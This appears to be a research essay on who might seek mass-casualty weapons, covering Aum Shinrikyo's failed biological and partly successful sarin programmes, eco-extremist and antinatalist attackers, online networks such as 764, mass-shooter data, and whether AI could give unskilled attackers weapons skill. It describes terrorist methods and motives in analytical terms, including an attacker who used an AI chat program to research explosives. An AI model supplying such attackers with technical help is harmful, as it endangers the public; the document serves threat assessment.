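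Some attackers are not driven by ideology. Torres's article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), also includes "idiosyncratic agents", such as school shooters, who simply want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

Most people who expect an apocalypse are harmless, and only those who think they must start it themselves are dangerous to others. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this group activists and distinguish them from passive believers, who prepare for the end but leave the destruction to God or other outside forces.

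Two groups with the same motive may also have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* lists four: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. These aims require very different capabilities. A group that hopes to provoke a war would rely on governments to do most of the killing, so it could try with a much smaller weapon, but it would have to predict how those governments would react. A group that plans to repopulate the Earth must leave it habitable.

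Writers on the subject sometimes blur these distinctions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) states that Aum sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". It also mentions R.I.S.E., which it describes as wanting to destroy only most of humanity. But Aum's leaders expected their own followers to survive, so neither group was omnicidal in Torres's sense. Both wanted to kill on an enormous scale, but they are not evidence that organized groups have tried to kill everyone.

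### How Aum Shinrikyo turned to violence

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed account of Aum's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. They interviewed former leaders in a Tokyo prison, several of whom had been sentenced to death. The interviews were short and unrecorded, and the head of the biological programme would not take part.

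Aum began as a yoga school. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partially blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. In 1985 a magazine published a photograph that seemed to show him floating in the air, and it attracted many followers. He soon described himself as a holy warrior with a mission to save the world. At first he taught that humanity could still avoid catastrophe if 30,000 people became monks and nuns. In his early sermons he upheld the Buddhist rule against killing.

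Aum grew quickly, but not nearly fast enough for this plan. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, of whom only 390 were monks or nuns. From August 1988 Asahara had taught that Aum would save its own community rather than the whole world. In 1989 he decided to hasten the end of the world.

By then Aum's leaders had already committed murder. In September 1988 a follower drowned by accident during training, and the leaders secretly burned the body to protect Aum's application for legal recognition as a religion. A friend of the dead man knew what had happened and wanted to leave, so in February 1989 five members killed him on Asahara's orders. Two months later Asahara offered a justification, teaching that if someone was accumulating bad karma, an enlightened person could kill them to spare them from hell and secure them a better rebirth. That November members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto,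 a lawyer for the families of Aum's recruits, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

Aum Shinrikyo's doctrine presented murder as a favour to the victim. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton titled his book on the group *Destroying the World to Save It*, which extends the same idea to everyone. A believer who accepts this idea can kill on a huge scale without hatred, and may even do so out of pity for the victims.

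Asahara also made it hard for anyone to object. According to one participant, he always assigned several people to a crime so they would watch one another, and each assumed that someone else would speak up if it was wrong. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, became depressed after taking part in the Sakamoto murders. Asahara locked him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told the researchers that he came out trusting Asahara. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that any leader resisted the later move from ordinary weapons to chemical and biological ones, or from chosen victims to random crowds.

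In February 1990 Aum spent about $7 million running 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament. All of them lost, and Asahara won only 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He had decided beforehand that defeat would be a sign from God to proceed with destruction, and he now taught that the public did not deserve saving. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the humiliating defeat as the apparent trigger for Aum's attempt to start the apocalypse. It may instead have confirmed a course Aum had already chosen, since the murders and the decision to hasten the apocalypse both came earlier.

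### Its money and its scientists

Monks and nuns gave Aum everything they owned. Other members paid for rituals, including one that cost thousands of dollars and involved drinking Asahara's blood. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, a hospital, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It bought land through a front company and acquired a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

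Danzig and colleagues profile six leaders closely involved in the weapons programmes. They included a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel, an engineer who had briefly worked for Japan's space agency, a virologist from Kyoto University's graduate school, and a chemist with a master's degree. None of the six seems to have joined to hurt anyone. Several were looking for explanations of strange mental experiences, or had read about yoga and supernatural powers and found their jobs dull by comparison.

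Aum recruited people for meditation and changed its aims once they had cut ties with their families. This weakens Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument that an individual who wants to destroy the world will usually lack the means, while a group will struggle to form because its members must share that wish. According to Bleek, only about a dozen people in Aum's inner circle personally carried out the crimes, and ordinary members who helped probably often did not know what they were helping with. A group that plans to end the world may therefore be able to use many people who would not have joined if it had been open about its plan.

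### Why the biological programme failed

In 1990 Aum's members drove trucks to two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. Asahara had meanwhile summoned his followers to a seminar on a distant island, promising that they would escape a coming disaster there. About 1,000 people attended and many became monks or nuns, so the cult emerged from the failed attack stronger. It turned to anthrax in 1992, released material in Tokyo in 1993, and then tried botulinum toxin again, but these attacks also failed.

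Seiichi Endo, the person in charge, was a virologist with little experience with bacteria. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that the work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Endo kept his position largely because of his religious standing and his success at raising money. Masami Tsuchiya, the most capable chemist, ranked lower, and less qualified superiors overruled him on technical questions.

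Secrecy made the problem worse. When Aum needed a bacteriologist, it chose from the members it already trusted instead of advertising for one, and it could not easily ask an outsider for a second opinion. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. Nobody independent could settle the question, so the group repeated its experiments without learning much from them. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, whose demands for attacks at short notice added to the problem.

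According to Bleek, Asahara eventually blamed his group's failed attempts at bioterrorism on Americans rather than on anyone involved. He concluded that they had exaggerated the danger to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

AI might weaken one of these obstacles by giving a secretive group technical advice that its own members could not provide. It would do less to overcome a leader's habit of promoting devout members over competent ones, or subordinates' fear of reporting a failure.

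### The sarin attacks

The chemical programme got further. Tsuchiya knew the field, and the group could find out much sooner whether its work had succeeded. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case against Aum. The wind changed and the judges survived, but Fox News reports that eight people died in a nearby apartment building. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. Global Security Newswire gives a combined death toll of 20 for the two attacks, one fewer than the sum of these figures.

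Aum built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but after an accident and other failures it shut the plant down in December 1994 without having produced any there. The group made all its sarin in laboratories, and it destroyed its purest stock a few months before the subway attack because it feared discovery. It then attacked in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the attack could have been far deadlier if the group had kept its purer sarin or released the poorer kind more effectively. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years.

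The police had missed many chances to intervene. They found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home after the family disappeared. In 1993 they collected samples from a building whose neighbours had complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even so, occasional visits and rumours of raids delayed the programme by frightening the leaders into dismantling equipment and suspending work. Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that fear of punishment reduced Aum's commitment to these weapons.

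Experts draw opposite lessons from Aum's history. Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, sees it as a reason for scepticism, since Aum had scientists and plenty of money but still failed to build true weapons of mass destruction. Danzig and colleagues put more weight on how Aum kept correcting its mistakes and returning to the project, and they warn that other terrorists are likely to find a way as well. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

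On biological weapons, Bergen has the stronger argument, because Aum's several rounds of attacks over three years harmed nobody. Bleek adds that Aum would probably have run into trouble at a later stage even if it had overcome its first problems. The warning is more persuasive for chemical weapons, since the death toll in Tokyo depended partly on bad luck and a rushed schedule. Still, one unusual cult is not enough evidence for a prediction about terrorists in general. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, observes that security services have continued to treat Aum as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism, so a single case strongly influences what officials expect.

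### Killing to spare nature

R.I.S.E., a radical environmental group in Chicago, plotted in 1972 to kill most of humanity with biological weapons. Its members wanted to repopulate the Earth themselves, as a small group of enlightened revolutionaries. They never came close to succeeding. Like Aum, they planned to be part of the new world, but they were acting on a political judgement about how people treat nature rather than on a prophecy. They also needed a way to survive the epidemic, which an attacker who wanted no survivors would not need.

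The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto described humans as an alien species and argued that only human extinction could guarantee the survival of the living Earth. It suggested using genetically engineered viruses to cause that extinction. But writing a manifesto takes far less commitment than developing a virus in a laboratory, and the group has no known attacks.

Pentti Linkola, an influential Finnish environmentalist, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. Yet he is remembered for his writing rather than for any violence. People can hold such opinions for decades without taking any steps to act on them, so an analyst who counted everyone with similar views as a potential attacker would greatly overestimate the number of potential attackers.

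Some of these writers borrow from deep ecology, a philosophy which holds that other living things have value apart from their usefulness to humans. Someone who accepts this may want a smaller human population, but smaller families would achieve that without violence, and most deep ecologists reject killing. Some militants also want something short of human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs because he wanted to destroy industrial civilization, not the human race.

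### Killing to prevent suffering

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a "benevolent world-exploder", a ruler who painlessly destroys humanity because dead people cannot suffer. Smart meant this as an objection to negative utilitarianism, which seems to imply that the ruler would be right to do this. Writing in 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted this reasoning as its programme.

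On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured several other people, and destroyed the clinic's building. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, summarizing a sworn statement that prosecutors filed in court, attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism" and antinatalism, which it describes as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist. According to the FBI's account in ASIS International, his writings argued that having children only exposes more people to suffering and death. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) quotes a recording in which he allegedly called himself "anti-life" and described fertility treatment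 as the epitome of the ideology he opposed.

Prosecutors also cited records from an unnamed AI chat program showing that Bartkus used it in January 2025 to research how to make powerful explosions. It is unclear from the summary whether the answers gave him information he could not have found elsewhere. The records are therefore good evidence that a man with anti-human beliefs turned to AI while preparing an attack, but they do not establish that AI increased his ability to carry it out.

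Prosecutors alleged that Bartkus also had human help. They accused Daniel Park, 32, of sending him chemicals for explosives and spending two weeks at his home, where the two ran experiments in a garage. Park and Bartkus had met in antinatalist forums online. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Poland deported him to the United States. Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports that Park died within weeks of being charged, so he was never tried.

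Bartkus's conduct resembles political terrorism more than an attempt at omnicide. He picked a symbolic target and left recordings explaining himself, which makes sense only if he cared what the survivors thought. He also used an ordinary bomb. The case is evidence that these beliefs can accompany lethal violence, but it provides little evidence that they lead people to seek CBRN weapons.

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into the world. It does not imply that anyone should kill people who already exist, and most antinatalists reject killing. If birth is wrong because the child cannot consent to it, then murder is wrong for much the same reason. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to choose to stop having children. An investigator would learn much more from a person's interest in weapons or approval of attacks than from their antinatalist views.

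### Are such attackers too disordered to succeed?

Aum provides plenty of support for the hope that anybody who wants to destroy humanity is too disturbed to manage it. Its members visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's ideas for earthquake machines, planned to mine uranium in Australia, and dreamed of giant mirrors in space. They spent time and money on all this while their more practical projects were failing.

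Aum Shinrikyo's members ran a large organization for years and made a nerve agent, so their strange beliefs did not make them incapable of chemistry. The beliefs hindered the group indirectly, by giving authority to the wrong people and putting Asahara's whims beyond criticism. Another apocalyptic group with a more patient leader might avoid some of these mistakes. Disordered thinking is more likely to stop an individual, because severe depression or delusions can make it very hard to keep up a long technical project alone, and nobody else is there to take over.

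*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario, classed as intentional omnicide by individuals, in which AI could remove this protection. Small groups rehearse the destruction of humanity in highly realistic simulations until they and their AI systems have solved every problem, which would spare them the slow and risky trial and error that held Aum back. Some want to end suffering or to punish humanity for its crimes, including harm to the environment. Others want AI to replace humans, or see killing everyone as the ultimate expression of power.

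This scenario is not evidence that such people exist or would succeed. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to answer people who ask how AI could lead to extinction, so it only has to be conceivable. They assume that acting out atrocities in simulations would lead more people to actually want omnicide, and that a simulation could be accurate enough to prepare someone for an attack on the entire world.

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge it extremely unlikely that terrorists will cause extinction or the collapse of civilization in the near to medium term. Their estimate is less reassuring about smaller attacks. Aum fell far short of starting the war it wanted, but it still sent thousands of people to hospital in a single morning.

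## Nihilistic violence and accelerationist networks online

Aum's followers gave up their homes and savings to live under one leader, but a teenager can now stay at home and find online groups that praise mass murder. These groups split and change their names too often to have much structure. Many belong to a wider scene called the Com, short for "the Community", whose members meet mostly on messaging services such as Discord and Telegram. Some members extort children, commit cybercrime or make hoax emergency calls that send armed police to a stranger's door, and a few have killed people.

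### Status and coercion

The best-known of these networks, 764, dates from 2021. FBI Boston described its methods in a letter to parents in February 2026. Members befriend a child through a game or social media, often by pretending to be romantically interested, and then use threats to make the child send sexual images, self-harm, hurt animals or commit violence. They watch some of this live and share the recordings, which they use for further blackmail. The offenders are often males under 25, and some began as victims. Jacob Ware, in Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, quotes researchers who found that 764 turns the people it abuses into abusers and recruiters.

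Members of these networks gain standing by being cruel and proving it. NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reports from court records that they share evidence of their acts to gain credibility, including livestreams and "lorebooks" (collections of recorded abuse). This favours harm that is quick to do and easy to film over slow projects such as growing bacteria, which could fail after a year and leave a member with very little to show the group.

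Members also share an admiration for past killers. *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, a Just Security article by analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, links one such subculture, the True Crime Community, to more than a dozen school shootings or foiled plots in the United States over 18 months. Its members glorify mass killers whether or not the killers had a political cause. In August 2025 an attacker shot dead two children at a Catholic church and school in Minneapolis. NCITE found that their guns and gear carried references to the Sandy Hook school shooting, the murder of women at a Montreal engineering school and the Pittsburgh synagogue attack. Those killers did not share a cause, so the Minneapolis attacker probably admired the killing more than the reasons for it.

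### Collapse as a means or an end

In extremism, accelerationism is the belief that violence should be used to hasten the collapse of society. *Nihilism and Terror* (Argentino and Gay, 2024) describes its militant form as mostly neofascist and transnational. Its adherents deliberately join or infiltrate online spaces where people already hold extreme views, and push those people towards violence. Neo-Nazi accelerationists expect white supremacists to prevail in the disorder after a collapse, so they have a political programme, however far-fetched.

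Federal authorities alleged that Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old from Wisconsin, murdered his parents to get the money and freedom to assassinate Donald Trump, which he hoped would start a revolution and "save the white race". According to NCITE, Casap's manifesto used material from the Terrorgram Collective, an online accelerationist group that the US government has designated as terrorist.

The ISD analysts find that members of 764 largely treat violence as entertainment and rarely have genuine ideological discussions, although some are neo-Nazis. *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026) gives their main motives as fascination with violence, sexual gratification and status within the network.

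Two smaller groups, No Lives Matter and the Maniac Murder Cult, are harder to classify. Their names suggest killing for its own sake, and Clifford notes that they tend to call themselves "misanthropic". But No Lives Matter publicly broke with 764 in 2024, complaining that it cared too much about Satanism and paedophilia and too little about neo-Nazi accelerationism. Clifford therefore classes both groups as white supremacists. Vision of Humanity's *The nihilistic violent extremist ecosystem* emphasizes what they share with 764, including misanthropy, a wish for societal collapse and loose boundaries between the groups. Both accounts could be right. Clifford relies largely on what the groups publish, which is good evidence of what the writers want but much weaker evidence of what motivates a 15-year-old who forwards it.

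An accelerationist who is serious about bringing down a society has a reason to seek something more destructive than a rifle, such as a CBRN weapon, and may be willing to work on it for years. Someone who wants notoriety within a chat group has less reason to seek one, because they can become notorious within days by filming a knife attack on a phone.

### The FBI's category and its critics

US law enforcement puts all these people in one category, "nihilistic violent extremism", a term the FBI began using in court filings in the spring of 2025. Casap's case was the second in which it appeared. The term covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction.

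The FBI's reported numbers have risen quickly. In May 2025 it had more than 250 investigations into 764, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). By February 2026, FBI Boston said more than 350 people were under investigation in 764 and similar networks. In November 2026, FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told a congressional committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism, as IANS's *US* (2026) reports. That was an increase of about 85 percent during the year, which implies it began with roughly 800.

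Arrests have grown too, but it is unclear by how much. The Daily Wire's *FBI sees dramatic increase in arrests of nihilistic violent extremism individuals* gives a rise of 490 percent in fiscal year 2025, including arrests by state and foreign police that resulted from FBI work. Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* repeats the figure and says that most of the cases involve 764, but also reports that arrests related to 764 rose by only 20 percent. These numbers are difficult to reconcile unless the FBI was also applying the new label to more kinds of case. NCITE had found more than two dozen arrests from the preceding few years that would have fitted the category had it existed. The growth in these figures, which count arrests rather than attacks, therefore reflects some mixture of more crime, more investigators and a new way of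 counting.

Critics object to the category itself. Clifford calls it a contradiction, because nihilists believe that nothing has a purpose, but the FBI's definition requires a goal. This is the least important objection, because investigators could work with an imprecise name if everyone knew whom it covered. The more serious problem is that people don't know. The ISD analysts point out that white supremacists and jihadists also hate society as a whole, and that many of them want it to collapse. Read literally, the definition covers most extremists but excludes school shooters who have no goal beyond killing. The FBI also applied the word "nihilistic" to the Palm Springs bomber, who had mocked nihilists in his posts and was trying to prevent suffering.

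The label can also hide a motive that the attackers have stated openly. After a shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, CBS News described the attackers as nihilistic violent extremists. Clifford found that the 75-page manifesto attributed to them mentions nihilism once, as something to fight against, and that both writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists. The journalist Ken Klippenstein argues in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism* that the Trump administration wanted a term that would draw attention away from right-wing violence.

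Ware thinks this charge is overstated, because officials had been struggling with such cases for years. In 2021 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, was already describing attackers who cared more about violence than ideology. Ware thinks a common term is useful to investigators in different offices, but agrees that prosecutors should have treated Casap as a white supremacist.

Clifford would stop treating 764 as extremist, partly because its members have boasted online of being a terrorist threat comparable to the Islamic State. FBI Boston says most of the people it is investigating in these networks want to destroy society, though it accepts that others want sex, status or company. Convictions may not resolve the dispute. In October 2026 Prasan Nepal, aged 21, pleaded guilty to conspiring to sexually exploit a child, which is a crime whatever the offender's view of society. The U.S.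 Department of Justice's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026) nevertheless describes him as the leader of an extremist network.

The critics are right that the category is too broad for estimating the danger of a mass-casualty attack. An unknown but probably large share of the 1,474 cases involve people who torment children online and have no plan to commit mass killings.

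### The plot to poison children in New York

Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian who called himself Commander Butcher, wanted to kill a crowd with poison. He was a leader of the Maniac Murder Cult (MKY), a neo-Nazi group. *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, gives the fullest account of his case. From about September 2021 he distributed a manifesto called the "Hater's Handbook", in which he urges readers to commit school shootings and other mass violence and claims to have murdered "for the white race". He visited Brooklyn in June 2022, and from that July he used Telegram to press others to carry out attacks for the group.

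*Georgian National Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes and a Mass Casualty Attack*, posted by MCAC, a Maryland police intelligence centre, says Chkhikvishvili believed that someone working undercover for the FBI was a prospective recruit. In November 2023 he began asking this person to carry out bombings and arson, and proposed that someone dressed as Santa Claus hand out poisoned sweets to children from racial minorities on New Year's Eve. In January 2024 he changed the target to Jewish children and Jewish schools in Brooklyn. He also sent manuals on making poisons, including ricin.

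Moldovan authorities arrested him in Chișinău in July 2024 and extradited him to New York in May 2025. That November he pleaded guilty to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin. On 13 May 2026 Judge Carol Bagley Amon sentenced him, aged 22, to 15 years in prison. According to JTA's *Neo-Nazi known as ‘Commander Butcher’ gets 15 years over plots targeting Jews*, she told the court that the sentence was for "his calls to action" and not for his views.

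Chkhikvishvili returned to the idea over several months, adapted it and supplied instructions, which is strong evidence of intent. The case is much weaker evidence of capability, because he expected a stranger to make the poison, deliver it and take the risk. That stranger worked for the FBI, so nobody can know whether a real follower would have agreed or managed to make anything harmful.

Two attackers who admired Chkhikvishvili chose simpler weapons than the poison he had been promoting to his contacts. In August 2024 a man stabbed five people outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey, after sharing a link to the handbook. In January 2025 a 17-year-old in Nashville shot one person dead at his school, injured another and killed himself. In a recording attributed to him, he said he was acting for the Maniac Murder Cult. Prosecutors say Chkhikvishvili incited both attacks. He encouraged such violence,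 but attackers from this scene often cite many influences, and either of these two might have found another text to follow.

### How members actually cause harm

The available counts use different units, so they cannot give a rate for each kind of violence, but they do suggest an order.

| Harm | Networks most involved | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coerced self-harm and sexual abuse | 764 and its offshoots | Over 350 people under FBI investigation in February 2026 |
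| Shootings | True Crime Community | More than a dozen US school shootings or foiled plots in 18 months |
| Stabbings and beatings | No Lives Matter, Maniac Murder Cult, some European members of 764 | Repeated attacks, including serial stabbings in Europe |
| CBRN weapons | Maniac Murder Cult | The New York plot, which got as far as instructions and solicitation |

The shootings and stabbings are a serious danger in their own right. The ISD analysts count at least eight incidents of mass violence linked to nihilistic subcultures in the United States in 2024, and find that these incidents killed twice as many people as ideological extremists did that year. With so few incidents, one attack can reverse the comparison. An Islamic State sympathizer drove into a crowd in New Orleans on the first day of 2025. If he had attacked a few hours earlier, those deaths would have counted toward the 2024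 total.

Very few of the known offenders look capable of developing a CBRN weapon. ISD analysts' examples of nihilistic violence include attacks by a 15-year-old girl in Wisconsin and a 16-year-old boy in Finland. *Jail time for Maine child in 764 marks turning point* (Kapko, 2026) reports on a federal case that led to the jailing of a child. Collecting instructions is common and is weak evidence of skill. When British police arrested an 18-year-old near London in 2020, they found more than 4,000 files with information on firearms and bombs, but NCITE mentions no attack. Members also tend to choose schools and churches, which are familiar, lightly guarded and take little preparation to attack.

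The more worrying possibility is that a patient accelerationist will use these networks to find helpers. Chkhikvishvili tried this, though he was only about 20 and seems to have had no scientific training. Someone older and better educated could recruit in the same places, but would still be choosing from mostly unskilled teenagers who like to show off and are poorly suited to a long, secret project. AI could supply some of the knowledge they lack, but it would do less about their impatience unless it shortened the work so much that an impulsive person could finish before losing interest.

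The networks clearly encourage violence, and their encouragement reaches far more people than Aum recruited in its early years. Most of these people will never hurt anyone outside the network, and many will leave as they grow up, but some will go on to study chemistry or biology. Righetti's one-in-a-million estimate may be too low for them, because it is based on scientists whom nobody had been urging to kill.

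## Mass shooters and suicidal attackers as possible users of these weapons

Many of the killers whom these online networks admire acted alone and belonged to no movement. Some people today also want to kill strangers indiscriminately and expect to die doing so, but they do not seek CBRN weapons. The argument for treating them as a latent pool of CBRN users is that they use guns because guns are what they can get, so some of them might use a far deadlier weapon if AI made one easy to obtain.

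Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in a January 2026 essay. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his fear that AI will raise the "disturbed loner who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill" to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. In another passage, reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei suggests that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, with the similar argument that hardly anyone both wants to use a biological weapon and knows how to make one, but that AI could give the knowledge to people who already have the motive.

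AI may be less able to supply discipline than skill, and the argument also assumes that these people would be willing to change weapons.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few common materials. Many cities would be destroyed, because any large population includes a few people who will do almost anything that is possible. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even if doing so greatly harmed them.

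This group is wider than the people who would press Torres's doomsday button. In the nuclear example, hundreds of people each destroy a single city, and none of them needs to want everyone dead. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He bases this figure on the diversity of human character, not on a count. Righetti's one in a million is a yearly rate of attempts among people who already have the skill, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

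Bostrom doubts that shrinking the residual, meaning the people willing to devastate civilization, would reduce the risk much. Nobody knows how many of them a future technology would require, and it might be one or thousands. If the number is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step of that range, halving the residual shrinks it by only about a third of a step. With three to six steps in the range, the risk falls by 5 to 10 percent, which is Bostrom's estimate.

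That reasoning applies to weapons so easy to use that almost everyone who tries will succeed. If most attempts fail, halving the number of people who try roughly halves the expected number of successes. In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalization, which looks more useful when a weapon is still hard to make. Bostrom also considers a harder case that requires a year's work by a semi-skilled team of five. Bostrom's examples for that case are Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, so even on this account, solitary killers matter mainly if the work becomes very easy.

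### What is known about mass shooters

Most of the detailed evidence on people who attack strangers comes from the United States. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) summarizes the researchers' own database of 198 public shootings since 1966, each of which killed at least four people. The Violence Project's *Research Database* gives further figures from the same data. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) starts with 370 shootings and examines the 171 in which the attackers had shown known warning signs. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) uses police files on 63 attackers and leaves out shootings that grew out of sudden fights.

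| | The Violence Project | Schildkraut and colleagues | Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 202, from 1966 to 2025 | 175, from 1999 to 2024 | 63, from 2000 to 2013 |
| Suicidality | 69% before or during the attack | 35% killed themselves at the scene | 48% had earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts |
| Planning | Evidence of significant planning for 31% | Average of 303 days in the 63 cases with known timing | A week or more for 77% of the 34 with known timing |
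| Motive | 26% left a manifesto, video or similar | 17% sought fame, 18% had ideological or political motives | 79% had a grievance, usually a personal one |

The Violence Project labels the 69 percent figure "prior suicidality", but the National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings Database Amasses Details* divides it into 30 percent who were suicidal before the shooting and 39 percent who were suicidal during it. Deaths are easier to establish. Peterson and Densley report that 35.5 percent of the attackers killed themselves and another 20 percent provoked the police into killing them.

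Suicidal attackers are hard to deter, but they may also struggle to finish a long project. Peterson and Densley compare many of these attacks to suicidal crises that also involve violence towards others. Of the 30 attackers in the FBI study who had earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts, 21 had them in the year before the shooting.

Nearly all suicidal people harm nobody else. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* suggests that blame partly explains the exceptions, because people who hold others responsible for their troubles may attack them, while people who see their troubles as a personal failure are more likely to die alone. Researchers disagree about whether suicide terrorists are also suicidal in the ordinary sense. According to CNA (2024), the criminologist Adam Lankford lists suicidality as one of three key similarities between suicide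 terrorists and mass shooters. However, Freilich and colleagues found that suicide attackers in American far-right and jihadist cases were no more likely than other attackers to have previously attempted suicide. Past attempts are a narrow measure, so Lankford could still be right about suicidal feelings.

The grievances are mostly personal. In the FBI study, a third of the attackers were mainly reacting to something another person had done to them, and a sixth to something an employer had done. Only four of the 63 acted mainly out of ideology or hatred of a particular group. Six more had other grievances, such as a general hatred of people, and seem closer to the indiscriminate killers that the latent-pool argument requires.

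Fame-seekers may be the most likely to want a deadlier weapon. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* reports Lankford's finding that they killed an average of 7.2 people per attack, compared with 3.0 for other mass shooters. They were also younger, with an average age of 20.4 compared with 34.5, so few could have had advanced scientific training. The Violence Project reports that 64 percent of all attackers in its data had at least finished high school, but this figure does not show how many had studied science. Most fame-seekers would probably depend heavily on AI for the technical work, like the lone novice in Zhang's profiles.

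### Why many would keep the gun

An attacker who wants to kill a particular person, such as the manager who fired him, has little use for a weapon that sickens strangers across a city. Silver and colleagues found that 64 percent of attackers had at least one particular victim or group of victims in mind, and that 73 percent had a known connection to the place they attacked. In Peterson and Densley's larger database, 55 percent had such a connection, but the share varied greatly by location. Every attacker at a factory or warehouse was an insider, while about four in five attackers at shops, restaurants and bars were outsiders. There are therefore a good deal fewer indiscriminate killers than mass shooters. Their number can grow, though, because a grievance against one person can become hatred of a whole institution or community, which the FBI treats as a sign of increasing danger.

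Attackers also seem attached to guns even when they have alternatives. In the sample that Schildkraut and colleagues studied, 51 attackers brought knives or other blades, and none used them. Seventeen brought explosives, and five used them. This is only modest evidence of attachment to guns, since a gun is usually the most effective of these weapons in a crowded room. The same attackers might choose differently if something much deadlier were equally easy to use.

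The planning figures cannot establish how many of these attackers would have kept working on a technical project for months, because shooting people did not require it. Planning time averaged 303 days across the 63 cases, but it ranged from less than a day to more than nine years, and the longest case alone adds about 50 days to the average. Planning can also consist of little more than thinking about an attack and choosing a place. Silver and colleagues separately measured preparation, the time spent obtaining weapons and equipment, which took a week or less in more than half of the cases where they could date it. About a third of the attackers already owned a gun that they had apparently not acquired for the attack.

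Research on restricting weapons offers an indirect test of whether attackers switch to another method when their preferred one is unavailable. The United States banned many assault weapons and large magazines from 1994 to 2004. *Public Mass Shootings* finds that fewer mass shootings occurred under the ban than the trend would have predicted. Other guns stayed legal, so the study considers why some people would not have used those instead. They may have wanted to kill as many people as they could and given up when the ban made this harder, or they may have wanted the close, active role in killing that a firearm gives them.

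The two explanations have opposite implications for CBRN weapons. People who gave up because they could not kill enough would be interested in anything deadlier, whereas people who want to face their victims would not. Peterson and Densley report that attackers used assault-style weapons in 60 percent of incidents since 2020, so many attackers do choose a deadlier weapon when one is available, though these weapons are still guns.

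Studies like this also don't show whether would-be shooters switched to knives or cars, because a count of shootings would fall either way. And they measure what happens when an easy method becomes harder, while the latent-pool argument concerns a hard method becoming easier. At most, the findings suggest that effort matters. If modest obstacles deter some attackers, the much larger obstacles to CBRN weapons probably deter many more, and removing those obstacles could have a real effect.

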